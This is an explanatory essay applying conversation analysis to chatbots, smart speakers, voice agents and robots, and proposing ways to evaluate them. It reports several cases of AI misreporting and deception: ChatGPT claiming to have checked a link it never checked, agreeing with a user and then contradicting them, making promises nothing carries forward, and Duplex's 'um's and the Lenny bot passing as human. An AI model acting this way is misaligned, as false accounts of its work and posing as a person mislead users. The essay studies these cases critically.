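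Conduct is accountable in two senses. The first is that other people can recognise it as a particular action. The encyclopedia entry *Ethnomethodology* (2017) describes actions as "observable and reportable". Anyone who passes a bus stop can see that the people there are queuing. The second is that people who depart from what others expect may have to explain themselves, though the entry notes that they seldom have to do so aloud. The two senses depend on each other. Somebody who walks to the front owes the others an explanation only because they can all see the queue. "I'm just asking the driver something" works as an explanation because it recasts the apparent queue-jumping as a different action.

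People also expect each other to know such things, so a local who jumps a queue can't excuse it by claiming not to know about queues. In a 1959 conference paper, *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), Garfinkel described ethnomethodology as a study of how people decide what is a fact in everyday life, including what they "hold each other to a knowledge of".

Lawyers and company directors use "accountability" differently, to mean who must answer for harm. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, mentions a report on school closures in the Norwegian city of Tromsø that cited eleven nonexistent sources. The people who wrote it admitted that they had relied on ChatGPT. Formal investigations followed, and they had to answer for the report. But a user who asks ChatGPT "Why did you say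 that?" is holding the chatbot accountable in Garfinkel's sense, whether or not it could be held legally responsible.

### Actions and intents

A patient who phones the clinic and says "My car's broken down" may be excusing herself for being late, asking to move the appointment, or hoping the doctor will phone her instead. The receptionist has to decide straight away which of these actions she is performing.

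Conversation analysts study actions, but chatbot developers usually work with intents. An intent is a label for what the user wants, such as "book appointment", and the software has to attach the right label to a message before it can start the matching task. This works well when people say outright what they want, but they often begin with a pre-sequence, talk that prepares for an action. Ros did this when she asked whether Tom was using the car.

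Pre-sequences can spare people from having to refuse. Stokoe, Albert and Pearl (2026), in *What is “conversational” about conversational technologies, products, and services*, describe a telephone agent who needed a customer's email address and first asked whether she had one. She didn't, so she had no request to turn down, and the agent could assure her that it wasn't a problem.

Stokoe and colleagues take their main example from a call to a holiday company. The customer explains why she is phoning instead of using the website, calling herself "a lady of a certain age" and saying she doesn't know what she has pressed. The salesperson laughs sympathetically and gives her room to continue, and the customer says "I'm trying t'do a booking". Stokoe and colleagues gave the customer's explanation to two versions of a bank's chatbot and to a language model from OpenAI.

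| Who or what responded | Response | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson | Laughed and let her go on | None, since she stated her request next |
| The bank's chatbot, one version | Suggested another chat elsewhere on the website, or a phone call | Starting again somewhere else |
| The bank's chatbot, 2025 version | Asked her to try again in a new message | Working out what was wrong with the old one |
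| The language model | Reassured her at length, then asked where and when she wanted to travel | Getting through the reassurance to reach the questions |

The bank also loses by sending customers to the telephone, because it installed the chatbot partly to reduce calls.

This comparison puts the bank's chatbot at a disadvantage. The language model asked about the customer's destination, so it must have had some indication that it was speaking for a travel company, whereas a bank doesn't sell holidays. Still, a bank clerk who heard the same remark would have realised that the customer needed help with a website and asked what she was trying to do.

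The remark also shows how a system could do well on a test of intents and still fail the customer. She hasn't yet said what she wants, so the most accurate label for her message is "none", and a test that compared labels would mark that correct. But she needs a sign to go on, and a system that only looks for a task to start has nothing to prompt it to give one.

The language model had the opposite problem. Stokoe and colleagues divide its reply into nine parts, including a late greeting, an "Oh", several rounds of reassurance, an offer to handle the technical work, and finally the questions. In one line it tells the customer that she can put the computer away and "rest your eyes", treating her joke at her own expense as a real infirmity. The salesperson simply laughed at the joke, which showed more understanding and took much less time.

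Asking about the trip was not necessarily a mistake. People often respond to a pre-sequence by anticipating the request, as Tom did when he suggested that Ros drop him off, and the questions could have saved the customer a turn. But the questions only fit a customer who wants a new holiday, and she might have been struggling to change one she had already booked. A brief "go on" would have left both possibilities open. This is one reply from one model, and nobody was there to respond to it, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way or whether customers mind.

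Users who know that a machine will answer everything may become careful about what they say. In *Everything counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed recordings of people with older, rule-based robots and with the most recent voice agents, and found that people in both situations took account of the constant risk of saying anything. Someone whose every passing remark sets off a full reply has little reason to lead up to a request gradually, and will probably learn to give orders instead.

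### Making sense of random advice

Recognising an action takes work, and people will do that work even when their conversational partner does not. The best-known demonstration is Garfinkel's experiment in which ten students put questions to someone they thought was a trainee counsellor and received yes or no answers. The students reflected on each answer before asking the next question, although Garfinkel had fixed the order of the answers beforehand from a table of random numbers.

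An invented example shows how a student could find advice in the counsellor's answers. He asks whether he should give up his evening job, then whether he should drop a course, and the answer to both questions is "no". He concludes that the counsellor thinks he can manage both. When he asks whether he can, the answer is again "no", so he decides that the counsellor meant all along that he can't manage both without help. The student himself reinterprets the earlier answers each time he gets a new one.

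Garfinkel's students often felt they knew what the counsellor meant beyond the one word he had said. Contradictions in the answers made some of them suspicious, but the suspicion tended to fade if the next answer agreed with their own view. Students who remained suspicious stopped taking the answers as advice and heard them as what Garfinkel called "mere speech", and for a while they were unwilling to continue.

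He attributed this readiness to find sense to what he called trust conditions. Each person in a conversation assumes that the others are following the same rules and are assuming the same of them. They treat each other as competent until somebody shows otherwise, and they let small oddities pass. Liars also depend on this trust, because a lie works only if the listener takes it as an ordinary statement, so trust in this sense is different from believing that the other person is honest.

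In *Large language models in everyday life*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024) suggest that the spread of language models may be the greatest natural experiment in human sense-making since Garfinkel's. Garfinkel's students found meaning in random words, so it is not surprising that fluent text impresses people when it comes from models that developers have tuned to please human raters. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld also set out to study how users reword their prompts until they get what they want, much as Garfinkel's students asked further questions when an answer puzzled them.

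The comparison is limited, however, because a chatbot's reply depends on the question, while the counsellor's next answer would have been the same whatever the student asked. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets one that works has received something he didn't supply himself. Garfinkel also knew that the students had supplied all the sense in the advice, because he had chosen the answers at random. People reading a chatbot log don't have that advantage, so they will find it much harder to tell how much of the sense came from the user.

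### What suspicion does to a conversation

The students became suspicious because of what the counsellor said, but people can also be suspicious before anyone has spoken. Google's Duplex is a system that telephones businesses and can pass for a person. In 2018, after Google had demonstrated it, a technology journalist's recording of a restaurant booking appeared online, and listeners searched it for signs that the caller was a machine. One pointed to a 1.5-second pause near the start, and another thought the caller had given the reason for the call too directly. The caller later turned out to be a person, one of those Google used to make calls while it trained the system.

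Nothing went wrong in the call, and the caller got the table. Listeners would not have noticed the pause or the directness if they had thought the caller was a person. At one point the caller began an answer with "it's" and changed it to "Her first name is Anna". A suspicious listener could take this for a software fault or a clever imitation of human hesitation, and either would count as evidence of a machine. But these listeners had nothing to do except judge the caller, while the woman at the restaurant, who knew that somebody was recording the call to show off Google's service, just took the booking.

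The telemarketers who reached Lenny, a recording of an old man with poor hearing, had more at stake. As he kept repeating himself, some decided that he was senile, which explained the repetition and let them go on treating him as a person. Callers said outright that they had reached an automated system in only about 5 per cent of 200 transcribed calls, although others may have realised it and hung up. Those who did realise it could also see that Lenny's earlier "yes, yes, yes", which had sounded like interest in the product, had not been an answer to anything they said.

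One caller asked "Are you a robot?" twice and then stayed on the line for more than 20 minutes. He had stopped trying to sell something and was examining a device. He repeated the same questions to see what would happen, commented on what he found, and invited a colleague to try it.

If machines are routinely passed off as human, people who pause too long or get to the point too quickly will be mistaken for machines. An agent that identifies itself as a machine at the start avoids this and can still be useful. Users of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot whose messages remind them that it isn't a real person, have reported feeling cared for.

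### Calling a chatbot to account

People who use ChatGPT know from the start that it is a machine, yet some still demand explanations from it. For a thesis, Erdal looked for such demands in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Among nearly a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and April 2024, Erdal identified 24 in which a user noticed an error and pursued it over several turns, and analysed six of them in detail.

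The mildest response was to offer the right answer as a question. A user who had asked about the asteroid Perdix wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" ChatGPT apologised and agreed, but didn't explain where the wrong number had come from. The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT blamed an error in the information and later added that it couldn't hallucinate, because it had no sensations. When the user pointed out that AI hallucination was well known, ChatGPT gave a definition that covered its own mistake, but still maintained that the mistake was something else. After one more attempt, the user gave up and asked about the asteroid again, this time with the correct number.

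Another user treated ChatGPT's errors as faults to work around. The user wanted a paragraph on Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to have her treatment withdrawn. ChatGPT first wrote that doctors had sterilised her without her consent, then that she was a teenager whose parents refused blood transfusions, and then that she was in a vegetative state. The user objected that she had made the decision herself. ChatGPT apologised and wrote "You are correct that", but then said she was in a coma and unable to decide. It got the case right only after the user supplied 175 words that matched a published account word for word. By then it had apologised three times in a row. The user never asked why it had made the mistakes, and thanked it at the end.

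A third user gave ChatGPT something like an exam. The user quoted some lines from a hymn and rejected ChatGPT's guesses at the title with "thats not the right song" and "thats wrong", without giving the right one. Between people, withholding the answer like this implies that the other person should know it. ChatGPT might have asked for the title, but it apologised and confidently named another wrong hymn. When the user finally typed the title in capitals, ChatGPT replied that the lines came from somewhere else. The user then told it to produce the lyrics, much as a teacher asks a question she already knows the answer to, and rejected two wrong sets before supplying the right ones.

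Users also tested ChatGPT without telling it that it had failed. One had looked up a passage by the ancient Greek writer Pausanias and couldn't find the lines that ChatGPT had quoted from it. The user asked for the full text of the passage, received a longer version of the same misplaced quotation, and left without comment. Counting complaints would miss this user, even though few others had better reason to complain.

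Erdal's thesis takes its title from a user's complaint to ChatGPT, which had given the user three dead links to a laptop manufacturer's support page. "I have to find it myself," the user wrote. "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." ChatGPT replied, "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked," although it had never checked a link. The user treats ChatGPT both as a disappointing appliance and as somebody who can be told off. Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for a machine that people treat in both ways.

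Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability". When users treat an error as something to answer for, the model produces text in the form of an answer, although it has no memory of why it wrote the original response. As evidence, Erdal notes that ChatGPT apologised when the user in the Nancy B. conversation wrote "that is incorrect", but not when the same user dealt with a later error by asking for a new version that left out the family.

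That contrast is weak evidence, because a person would probably do the same. Someone asked to remove a sentence removes it, and someone accused of a mistake apologises. If anything, the model responded appropriately to two different actions. The content of the replies supports Erdal's case better. ChatGPT referred to a check it hadn't made, and told a user "You are correct" just before contradicting the user.

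The thesis can't show how common runs of apologies are, because Erdal found 19 of the 24 conversations by searching for pairs of successive ChatGPT replies that each contained an apology near the beginning. The searches also excluded conversations containing computer code. The models were GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, which couldn't look at web pages in these conversations, so dead links of this kind should be less common now. How users respond to a false answer may well have changed less.

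### Apologies and promises with nothing behind them

When people apologise, they accept that something went wrong so that both parties can move on, and they give the other person something to hold against them if it happens again. A promise depends almost entirely on what happens later. In the same reply to the laptop user, ChatGPT wrote that it would do its best to help "in the future", but nothing in the system carried that promise beyond the conversation, so the next customer with the same laptop could have received the same three dead links.

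Sceptics think that this emptiness extends to everything a language model writes. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* (2026) bases the argument on a 1971 chapter by Lawrence Wieder, one of Garfinkel's first students. According to Wieder, people work out what a word means in the situation they are in rather than applying it by fixed rules, and others can correct them, so they may lose face. The blog post calls this work "situated, accountable, correctable" and argues that a language model's use of words is none of these. On this view, a chatbot risks nothing by apologising because it has no face to lose, so the user learns nothing from the apology.

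Users do correct chatbots and sometimes get a better answer, so the claim about correction goes too far. A defender could also use ethnomethodology to answer the sceptics. Garfinkel looked for an action's meaning in what people did with it, not in the speaker's inner state. If a user reads "I apologize", sees that the new paragraph is right and carries on, the apology has done what apologies do at that point in a conversation. Call-centre workers routinely apologise for rules they didn't make and can't change, to customers they will never speak to again. Customers accept these apologies because the company is accountable for what the worker says.

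The defence holds for the part of an apology that concerns what has already happened, provided that the next answer is different. Alnasser and colleagues found that it often isn't, and the user who wrote about Nancy B. had to read each new version closely to see whether it had changed. An apology followed by an unchanged answer is worse than no apology, because trust conditions lead people to take it at face value.

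Explanations raise a harder problem because a chatbot may have no record of what it did. People are unreliable about their own reasons too, but someone who says "I checked it last week" can be questioned further, and others may know whether it is true. GPT-3.5 had no record of past checks to consult, so its statement about the link was only a plausible thing to say. If a system does open web pages and logs them, the user or the operator can check the same statement against the log.

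Similarly, when a clinic's voice agent says "I'll text you the time tomorrow", the patient can rely on that promise much as she would rely on a receptionist's, provided the agent schedules the message and the clinic answers for any failure. Nobody needs to settle whether the agent is sincere. If the agent hasn't scheduled the message, the patient may wait for a text that won't arrive. The transcript is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to check the next day whether the message arrived. An agent that can't send texts should tell the patient the time during the call.

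## Robots and smart speakers among people

A voice agent on the telephone can safely treat a caller's speech as addressed to it, but a robot in a museum or a smart speaker in a kitchen can't, because people in a room also talk to each other, often about the machine. They also look at the person who should speak next, hold up fingers to answer a question, and lower their voices to keep a remark from someone. Conversation analysts use the term "participation framework" for who is taking part and in what role. One person may speak to a second while a third listens without being expected to answer, and these roles can change many times a minute.

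### A robot that talks past its own stopping points

Majlesi, Cumbal and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Turn-Taking in Human-Robot Interactions*, analysed video of 15 sessions in which two people played a Swedish language game with Furhat, a robot head and shoulders with a projected face. They looked only at the introductions, when the robot followed a fixed script. A researcher in another room could pause the script at only two points, to give each person time to answer.

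The robot Furhat cleared its throat, turned to the person on its left, said "hi" and waited 0.6 seconds. It gave its name and waited another 1.7 seconds. It then turned to the person on its right, asked "what's your name?", waited 0.3 seconds and added "and where do you come from?"

In the script, the last of these silences was a pause between two questions, but under the 1974 rules it was a TRP, and the person on the right was obliged to answer. Anyone who answered at normal speed had barely started when the robot asked the second question. Some people ignored the overlap and finished what they were saying. Others broke off and started again at the next opportunity. Majlesi and colleagues report that people treated every such overlap as a problem.

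The greetings were odd too. People normally return a greeting almost at once, but nobody in the 15 sessions did so in the 0.6 seconds after Furhat's "hi". In nine sessions somebody greeted the robot after it had given its name, in two somebody did so after the first pair of questions, and in four nobody greeted it at all. A test that checked only whether both sides had said hello would pass 11 of the 15 sessions, although none contained a normal exchange of greetings.

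Since Furhat followed a script, the study can't show how well a robot's software takes turns. It is better evidence about people, who applied the ordinary rules to a machine from the start, although none had been in this situation before.

People adapt to a robot over a longer session. Majlesi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hannah Pelikan and Mathias Broth, who filmed people playing charades with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The players soon shortened their turns, chose simpler words and spoke more distinctly. According to Rudaz and colleagues, they also gradually learned when to talk, because Nao could hear them only during short periods. Overlaps and long silences continued, however. Nao's speech recognition would probably have scored higher at the end of a game than at the start, but only because the players had changed how they spoke.

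### A smart speaker at dinner

Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month. Whenever a separate recorder detected the word "Alexa", it saved the minute of sound before and the minute after. The recordings total more than six hours and contain 883 requests. The paper concentrates on one family, the Kents, at a Mother's Day dinner with their two children, both about ten years old.

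Susan, the mother, wants to play a music quiz called Beat the Intro on the Echo. Before giving it any command, she tells the family that she would like to play "in a minute". The son objects. Carl, the father, points out that it is Mother's Day, and both parents tell the boy to keep eating. Susan's announcement has no effect on the Echo, but it matters to the family because telling the device to start a quiz also proposes the game to everyone at the table.

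Later the daughter says "Alexa", and Susan tells her to hold on. The girl finishes her command anyway, and music starts to play. A log would record that the device carried out the command correctly, but not that this settled an argument at the table in the girl's favour.

The Kents also fitted their talk around the device. Users tended to say "Alexa", pause for about a second and then give the command, and other people spoke during the pause. Carl said a quiet "yeah" in one pause and asked "is it called beat the intro?" in another. When Susan began a later command, the laughter died down and everyone waited quietly for 4.5 seconds, but the device did not respond.

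All four family members had to help start another quiz. Susan said "set us a family quiz", and the Echo replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard. This reply was unhelpful because she had given an instruction, and the likely problem was the word "set". The daughter and then the son tried almost the same words. Carl said just "family quiz" and then "enable family quiz", and the Echo finally offered to start one. The family found the right command by trial and error, with almost no help from the Echo's replies, although a measure of task success would count the exchange as successful.

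Porcheron and colleagues conclude that "conversational interface" is the wrong name for such a device. People use it during a conversation, but they don't treat its replies as part of that conversation. If a person had treated Susan's instruction as a question, she might have explained what she meant, but with the device, the Kents just tried different wording. Porcheron and colleagues suggest that designers think instead about requests and responses, and what each response lets the user do next.

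That is good advice for any voice system, but the broader conclusion partly reflects the Echo of the time, which relied on fixed commands. A current language model would have little trouble with "set us a family quiz", and people might respond differently to its replies. The study also used only audio, so it can't show whether the Kents exchanged looks or gestures while keeping quiet for the device.

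### Saying yes to a robot

In *Unraveling the thread*, Tisserand, Stephenson and colleagues (2024) studied encounters with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, in a French university library. Visitors were free to use the robot, ignore it or walk away from it. Tisserand and colleagues point out that volunteers in a laboratory, by contrast, may put up with a robot's failures in order to meet the experimenter's expectations.

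Pepper greeted people and asked, "can I help you?" In five of the paper's examples, the visitor said yes, but four of the five answers came after half a second or more, and several began with "uh". One visitor said yes but didn't know what the question was when a companion asked. Another said yes and then asked Pepper how it could help. A count of accepted offers would still make the greeting look successful. In another example, Pepper offered information or directions, and somebody hesitated for 1.7 seconds and then asked for a coffee.

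These visitors hesitated as if about to refuse and then accepted, probably because they didn't need help or didn't know what the robot was for. Tisserand and colleagues suggest that designers either drop the offer or have the software respond to the hesitation. An evaluator could count quick and hesitant acceptances separately.

They define a failure by four things together: what the people and the robot did in relation to conversational norms, whether the people treated it as a problem, what the software did, and whether methods exist to deal with it. The last helps engineers decide what to work on, but an evaluator should leave it out, because an encounter that nobody knows how to fix is still a failure for the visitor. Whether people treated something as a problem is essential evidence, but an evaluator who relies on it alone will miss failures that people quietly covered up.

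### From rule-based robots to ChatGPT

The Echo and Pepper worked from fixed rules, so language models might make most of this effort unnecessary. To test this, Rudaz and colleagues compared two sets of recordings in French. One contains 100 encounters between museum visitors and a rule-based Pepper in 2022. The other contains 11 encounters from 2025, in which people at home in Brittany used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode while playing cards or reading the newspaper. The researchers chose three episodes for close analysis.

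In the museum, a man called Tom talks to the robot Pepper while his companion Ana watches. He leans towards Pepper and speaks loudly, slowly and clearly. When he talks to Ana, he turns towards her and speaks so softly that the recording equipment barely picks him up. Tom says goodbye, and Pepper asks whether he has to leave. He apologises and says he does. Pepper then makes a series of arm movements, ending with one fist in the air. Tom watches, hesitates, raises his own fist and says "salut", a casual French goodbye. They wish each other a good day, and the encounter seems to have ended well.

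Pepper then asks Tom again whether he has to leave. Tom answers a second time, changing his verb to the one Pepper used, and says "salut" again. "Salut" can also mean "hi", which may be why Pepper replies "hello". Tom and Ana then give up. They talk to each other at normal volume and walk out while the robot waves. The first farewell had looked successful because Tom treated a puzzling arm movement as a gesture and found a response that suited it.

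In the second episode, Cédric is at a card table, learning a game from ChatGPT on his phone, while two players who know the game better, Guillaume and Adrien, listen. When Cédric asks how many cards each player gets, Guillaume mouths "three" and holds up three fingers. Cédric asks ChatGPT again, and it recommends ten. Adrien softly asks Guillaume about this, and Guillaume shakes his head and holds up three fingers again. Cédric then tells ChatGPT that his friend would prefer three, and it replies that three is perfect for beginners. Adrien smiles and laughs quietly.

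A transcript of the ChatGPT session would contain a question, an answer, a preference and a polite adjustment. It wouldn't show that a more experienced player had rejected the answer, or that Cédric had presented this correction as a preference.

Rudaz and colleagues call exchanges like Guillaume and Adrien's "aside sequences". People at a table often make remarks meant for only some of the others, but they usually trust the rest not to join in. These players instead made sure that ChatGPT couldn't hear them. They didn't hide from the phone's camera, because only speech made ChatGPT respond.

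The third episode shows someone learning to do this. A woman with macular degeneration, who can't read without special equipment, is using a voice agent for the first time and wants ChatGPT to read her a newspaper article. When it pauses, she says "yes", "alright" or "okay", as people do to encourage a reader to go on. Five times, ChatGPT starts its next sentence, cuts itself off and begins again a second or more later. One "yes" is too quiet to have any effect. After the fifth interruption, she twists her mouth and clicks her tongue, as people do when they have made a slip. She gives no more of these signals in the remaining minutes, and ChatGPT doesn't cut itself off again.

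This improvement came entirely from the user. ChatGPT would seem to do much better in the second half of the session if an evaluator counted false interruptions per minute, but it still couldn't distinguish encouragement from an attempt to take the turn.

In all three episodes, the machine responded to any speech it detected, whoever the speaker was addressing, and to nothing else. Rudaz and colleagues attribute this to turn-taking based on silence detection. Pepper used this method, and they infer from OpenAI's documentation that ChatGPT did too. A better language model had improved the content of the agent's speech but had done little to improve its timing.

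The phone agent's better hearing may even have made more work for the people around it. Tom and Ana could keep Pepper from hearing a remark by turning away and speaking quietly, whereas the card players whispered, mouthed words and used their fingers. But a museum robot at some distance and a phone on a quiet table are very different settings, and the researchers don't claim that newer agents generally demand more effort. One of the card players, Adrien, was also one of the researchers, so he had a professional interest in how people behave around voice agents.

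The study gives good reason to doubt that better language models alone will solve these problems, but it is much weaker evidence against better voice systems solving them. Rudaz and colleagues argue that present problems shouldn't be dismissed on the grounds that a future system may fix them, since people have to deal with the systems they have. However, those systems have changed since 2025, and a full-duplex model such as GPT-Live could in principle treat the newspaper reader's "yes" as encouragement.

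An agent at the card players' table has a harder task, because it must work out whom each remark is for and recognise when to stay out of the conversation. Predicting the next speaker in a meeting is part of this task, and gaze helps with that. Rudaz and colleagues cite an experiment by Żarkowski in which one robot used gaze information and let people talk to each other after each of its turns, instead of speaking at every silence. People found it more cooperative and intuitive than a robot that relied on speech alone. Because the two robots differed in both respects, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from gaze.

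### When ChatGPT takes part and when it is a text

People also decide whether a machine is taking part. In *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, Klowait and Erofeeva (2026) analysed video of people using ChatGPT and found that users treated it sometimes as a humanlike conversation partner and sometimes as a fixed document, depending on how they fitted it into the timing of their activity.

An invented example shows the difference. Two friends planning a trip ask ChatGPT for a route. They stop talking while the answer appears, then respond to it at once with "but that's too far for one day". By pausing and then replying, they treat the answer as a turn in the conversation. Ten minutes later, one of them scrolls back to the same answer and points to the name of a town, as she might on a map. She is now consulting it as a text, and nobody waits for ChatGPT to say anything.

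A chat log records each answer only once, with the time it was sent. *Correct abstract* (2025), a talk abstract circulated by Language Machines, warns that dividing an interaction into separate messages can obscure turn-taking and how people make sense of things together. Evaluators need different standards for an answer as a turn in conversation and as a document to return to later. A long answer may work poorly as a turn, because it keeps two people waiting in silence, but well as a document.

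### Recording the work that people do

If people help a machine interact, its score partly measures their help. In *‘Playing the robot’s advocate’*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2024) studied a large collection of recordings of museum visitors with a robot. They found that bystanders repeatedly described the robot's actions aloud, where the main speaker could hear. If a robot raises its arm for no obvious reason and a bystander says "it's waving at you", the visitor can wave back. Someone who counts successful greetings will credit the robot, although the bystander turned the movement into a greeting.

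The same system may perform differently with different people. Klowait's *Localizing the Political Power of Technological Objects* summarises a 2024 study of an AI system that explains things to users and responds to signs of whether they have understood. The system worked well only when people treated it as a partner in building the explanation. Whether they did depended partly on the screen layout and their assumptions about the system.

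To measure this help, an evaluator has to record the room as well as the machine's inputs and outputs. The studies above suggest what to look for:

| What people do | What is needed to detect it | Does the machine's own log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a command that failed | Audio | Yes, though it may not show that several people took turns |
| Fall silent so that the machine can hear | Audio of everyone present | No, because the silence looks like an ordinary quiet room |
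| Answer or correct the machine by gesture | Video | Usually not |
| Tell each other what the machine is doing | Audio and video | Only if its microphone picks up the remark |
| Stop saying "yes" or "mm-hm" | A comparison of early and late parts of the session | Only the first few, if they interrupted it |

Reviewers could mark each instance of people helping the machine on the recording and note whether it came before or after the machine succeeded. They would need a rule for deciding what counts as help, since people in a kitchen may be quiet for reasons unrelated to the Echo. Laughter that stops as soon as somebody says "Alexa" is good evidence of help, but a silence that had already begun is not.

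A test can then report successes with and without help separately. For example, if 40 pairs of visitors ask a library robot for directions and 30 pairs find the right room, the usual success rate would be 75 per cent. But if one visitor had to reword the other's question or explain the robot's answer in 18 of those 30 cases, the robot succeeded without visible help in only 12 cases, or 30 per cent. Some of the 18 pairs might have managed without the help, so the robot's true ability could lie anywhere between the two figures. A large gap between them means the robot may do much worse with people who come alone.

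Testing visitors who come alone would check this more directly. But a companion can also make the robot's task harder by adding talk that isn't meant for it, so comparing pairs with single visitors would measure the two effects together. Asking companions to keep quiet would remove their help, but it would also make the library much more like a laboratory.

Some help is also normal when people talk to a human librarian. A friend may explain the librarian's directions or repeat a question the librarian missed. The test should therefore compare the robot with a person at the same desk who answers similar questions from similar visitors. If companions step in far more often with the robot, the difference is a reasonable estimate of the extra work it creates, but if the rates are the same, their help is little evidence about the robot.

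## How to build a test from conversation analysis

To compare a machine with a person in the same job, an evaluator has to decide which moments of the conversation to compare and what counts as success at each. Conversation analysts have published two proposals. One is to compare recordings of a machine with recordings of people in the same kind of call, and the other is to try short scripted moves on the machine and see how it responds. Neither produces a success rate by itself, but an evaluator can combine them into a test that does.

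### The Conversational Action Test

Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, took their starting point from the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators question suspects to find out who is an android. They think this is the wrong thing to find out. Their own test concerns actions, and asks whether a caller, human or not, does what the call requires at a given point. It has seven steps:

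1. Choose a setting that conversation analysts have already studied, such as calls to a doctor's surgery.
2. Collect recordings of the machine in that setting.
3. Collect recordings of people doing the same things in a similar setting, in calls that would have taken place anyway.
4. Transcribe and analyse both sets by the usual methods of CA.
5. Pick practices to compare. Define each one, state observable criteria for recognising it, review what earlier studies found, and compare how the machine and the people use it.
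6. Ask whether the machine uses the practice competently, and whether the other party treats it as a competent participant.
7. Note any problems that designers could fix.

They tried this on Duplex, Google's telephone booking system, using five complete calls and some fragments that Google had published to promote or explain the system. They compared these with older recordings that conversation analysts share and with their own collections of 100 to 3,000 calls to doctors, vets and a university.

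The five Duplex recordings can show that the system was able to do something, but they are weak evidence of how well it usually worked. Google seems to have edited them and presumably chose calls that went well. It also used human workers for up to a quarter of the bookings made through its Assistant app, so the researchers had to assume that Duplex was the caller.

Duplex handled openings with little trouble. The person who answers a business telephone usually speaks first. The caller then returns the greeting and says why they are calling, at a point Schegloff named the anchor position. Albert and colleagues therefore used the criterion that the caller should return any greeting and move on to the first topic. Duplex met this criterion in a call to a hair salon by saying "Hi" and then that it wanted to book a haircut for a client.

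Some openings need a second summons. The ringing telephone is the first, and a caller who doesn't hear a proper answer can say "Hello?" as the second. A mother who phoned a university about her daughter's exam results went through several hellos, some overlapping with the call-taker's, before she could explain why she was calling. Duplex said "Hello?" in three calls. Each time, the worker said hello again, and Duplex then said why it was calling.

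Albert and colleagues count these restarts as successes, though they call Duplex's use of them relatively crude. The criterion is probably too generous, because Duplex may have stalled some of these calls itself. In two of the three, the worker had just asked how they could help, so it was Duplex's turn to speak, and the transcripts show no trouble before its "Hello?" except its own silence of 0.8 seconds.

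Callers often say "um" or "uh" just before giving the reason for the call, even when they are having no trouble speaking. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a man phoning the police says "uh" three times while asking them to go to an address. The operator interrupts him, and when he starts again he keeps the first "uh" and drops the other two. The first one apparently has a specific function in that position. Duplex's developers gave a different reason for its "um"s, saying that they covered processing delays. Critics thought they were there to deceive, and Fortune (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the practice horrifying.

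Duplex put its "um" in the same position even when the opening ran long. In one call, it first said that it was Google's automated booking service and would record the call, then said "um" immediately before asking for a table. Albert and colleagues suggest that the system may have learned this little-known pattern from large numbers of recorded calls. They also report other "um"s that seemed out of place, but don't reproduce any. We still don't know what the well-placed ones do for the listener. Placing an "um" correctly also doesn't address Tufekci's criticism, since it would deceive people more effectively.

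Duplex did worst at repair. In one call, it asked to reserve a table for "Wednesday the seventh". After 1.8 seconds the restaurant worker asked, "For seven people?" Duplex replied that the table was for four. The worker then asked when, and suggested "Today? tonight?" just as Duplex was saying the booking was for next Wednesday at six.

The worker had heard "seventh" as the size of the party and missed the date. Duplex corrected the number of people but didn't address the mishearing. A caller who had recognised it might have said, "No, the seventh. There are four of us." Duplex still passed by the basic criterion, which is that both parties complete the repair and carry on with the booking.

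Albert and colleagues' two further complaints, that Duplex's repairs were insufficiently precise, are less convincing. When a worker asked "Sorry, what day?", Duplex answered with both the day and the date, and when another asked it to start a phone number again, it began with "The number is". "What day?" can mean the date as well as the day of the week, and somebody filling in a bookings diary needs both. An evaluator has to decide how to classify such replies before looking at any results.

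Albert and colleagues describe Duplex as withdrawn, which is true of the version they studied. The technology stayed in use in other Google products, however, and now makes calls for users of the Gemini app, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (November 2026). Faisal reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026) that it runs on Gemini 4 models instead of a separately trained dialogue model for each type of call, and that it tells people it is automated. Albert and colleagues' findings are therefore weak evidence of how Duplex performs today.

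### Why passing as human proves little

Lenny is a voice agent that keeps telemarketers on the telephone by playing 16 recorded lines in the character of an elderly man. It plays the next line when the caller stops talking, without recognising anything the caller has said.

Albert and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of how Lenny's lines achieve their effect. The early ones are written to agree with almost anything. Some begin with "by the way", which prepares the caller for a remark that doesn't follow from the last one. In others Lenny asks whether the caller is still there, which works as a second summons, so the caller starts again. In *How Lenny the bot convinces you that he is a person*, Relieu attributes much of the effect to Lenny's long, story-like turns, which give him a character that callers can relate to.

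Lenny shows that the two questions in the sixth step of the test can have different answers. Most callers treat him as a competent if tiresome participant, at least for a while, so he passes on that question. But if a caller asked him "Sorry, what day?", he would play whichever line came next, which would be the right one only by luck. Callers' beliefs about him depend mostly on what they expect from a stranger who answers the telephone, so those beliefs are poor evidence of what he can do.

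### Interactive probes

Natural recordings rarely contain enough examples of one practice to give a reliable success rate. In *Interactive probes*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) propose that testers create the examples themselves, using interactive probes. A probe is a short scripted move that tests how a dialogue agent handles one kind of action sequence.

They argue that the usual measures of humanness, coherence and fluency don't target particular abilities and rarely help a developer decide what to change. A coherence score of three out of five for a whole conversation might reflect one serious misunderstanding or a string of small lapses. A score for a single reply covers too little, because repair takes several turns and one reply isn't enough to judge whether it worked. An action sequence includes the problem, the response and the outcome, but is still short enough for a developer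 to find the turn where it failed.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) gives another reason to test sequences. Some breakdowns damage the means by which people normally notice an error. Suppose a patient asks for Friday and the clinic's agent answers, "Thursday at ten, as you asked." The reply is fluent and offers a real appointment, but it misstates what the patient said. If she says "fine" without listening closely, both will go on as if she had wanted Thursday.

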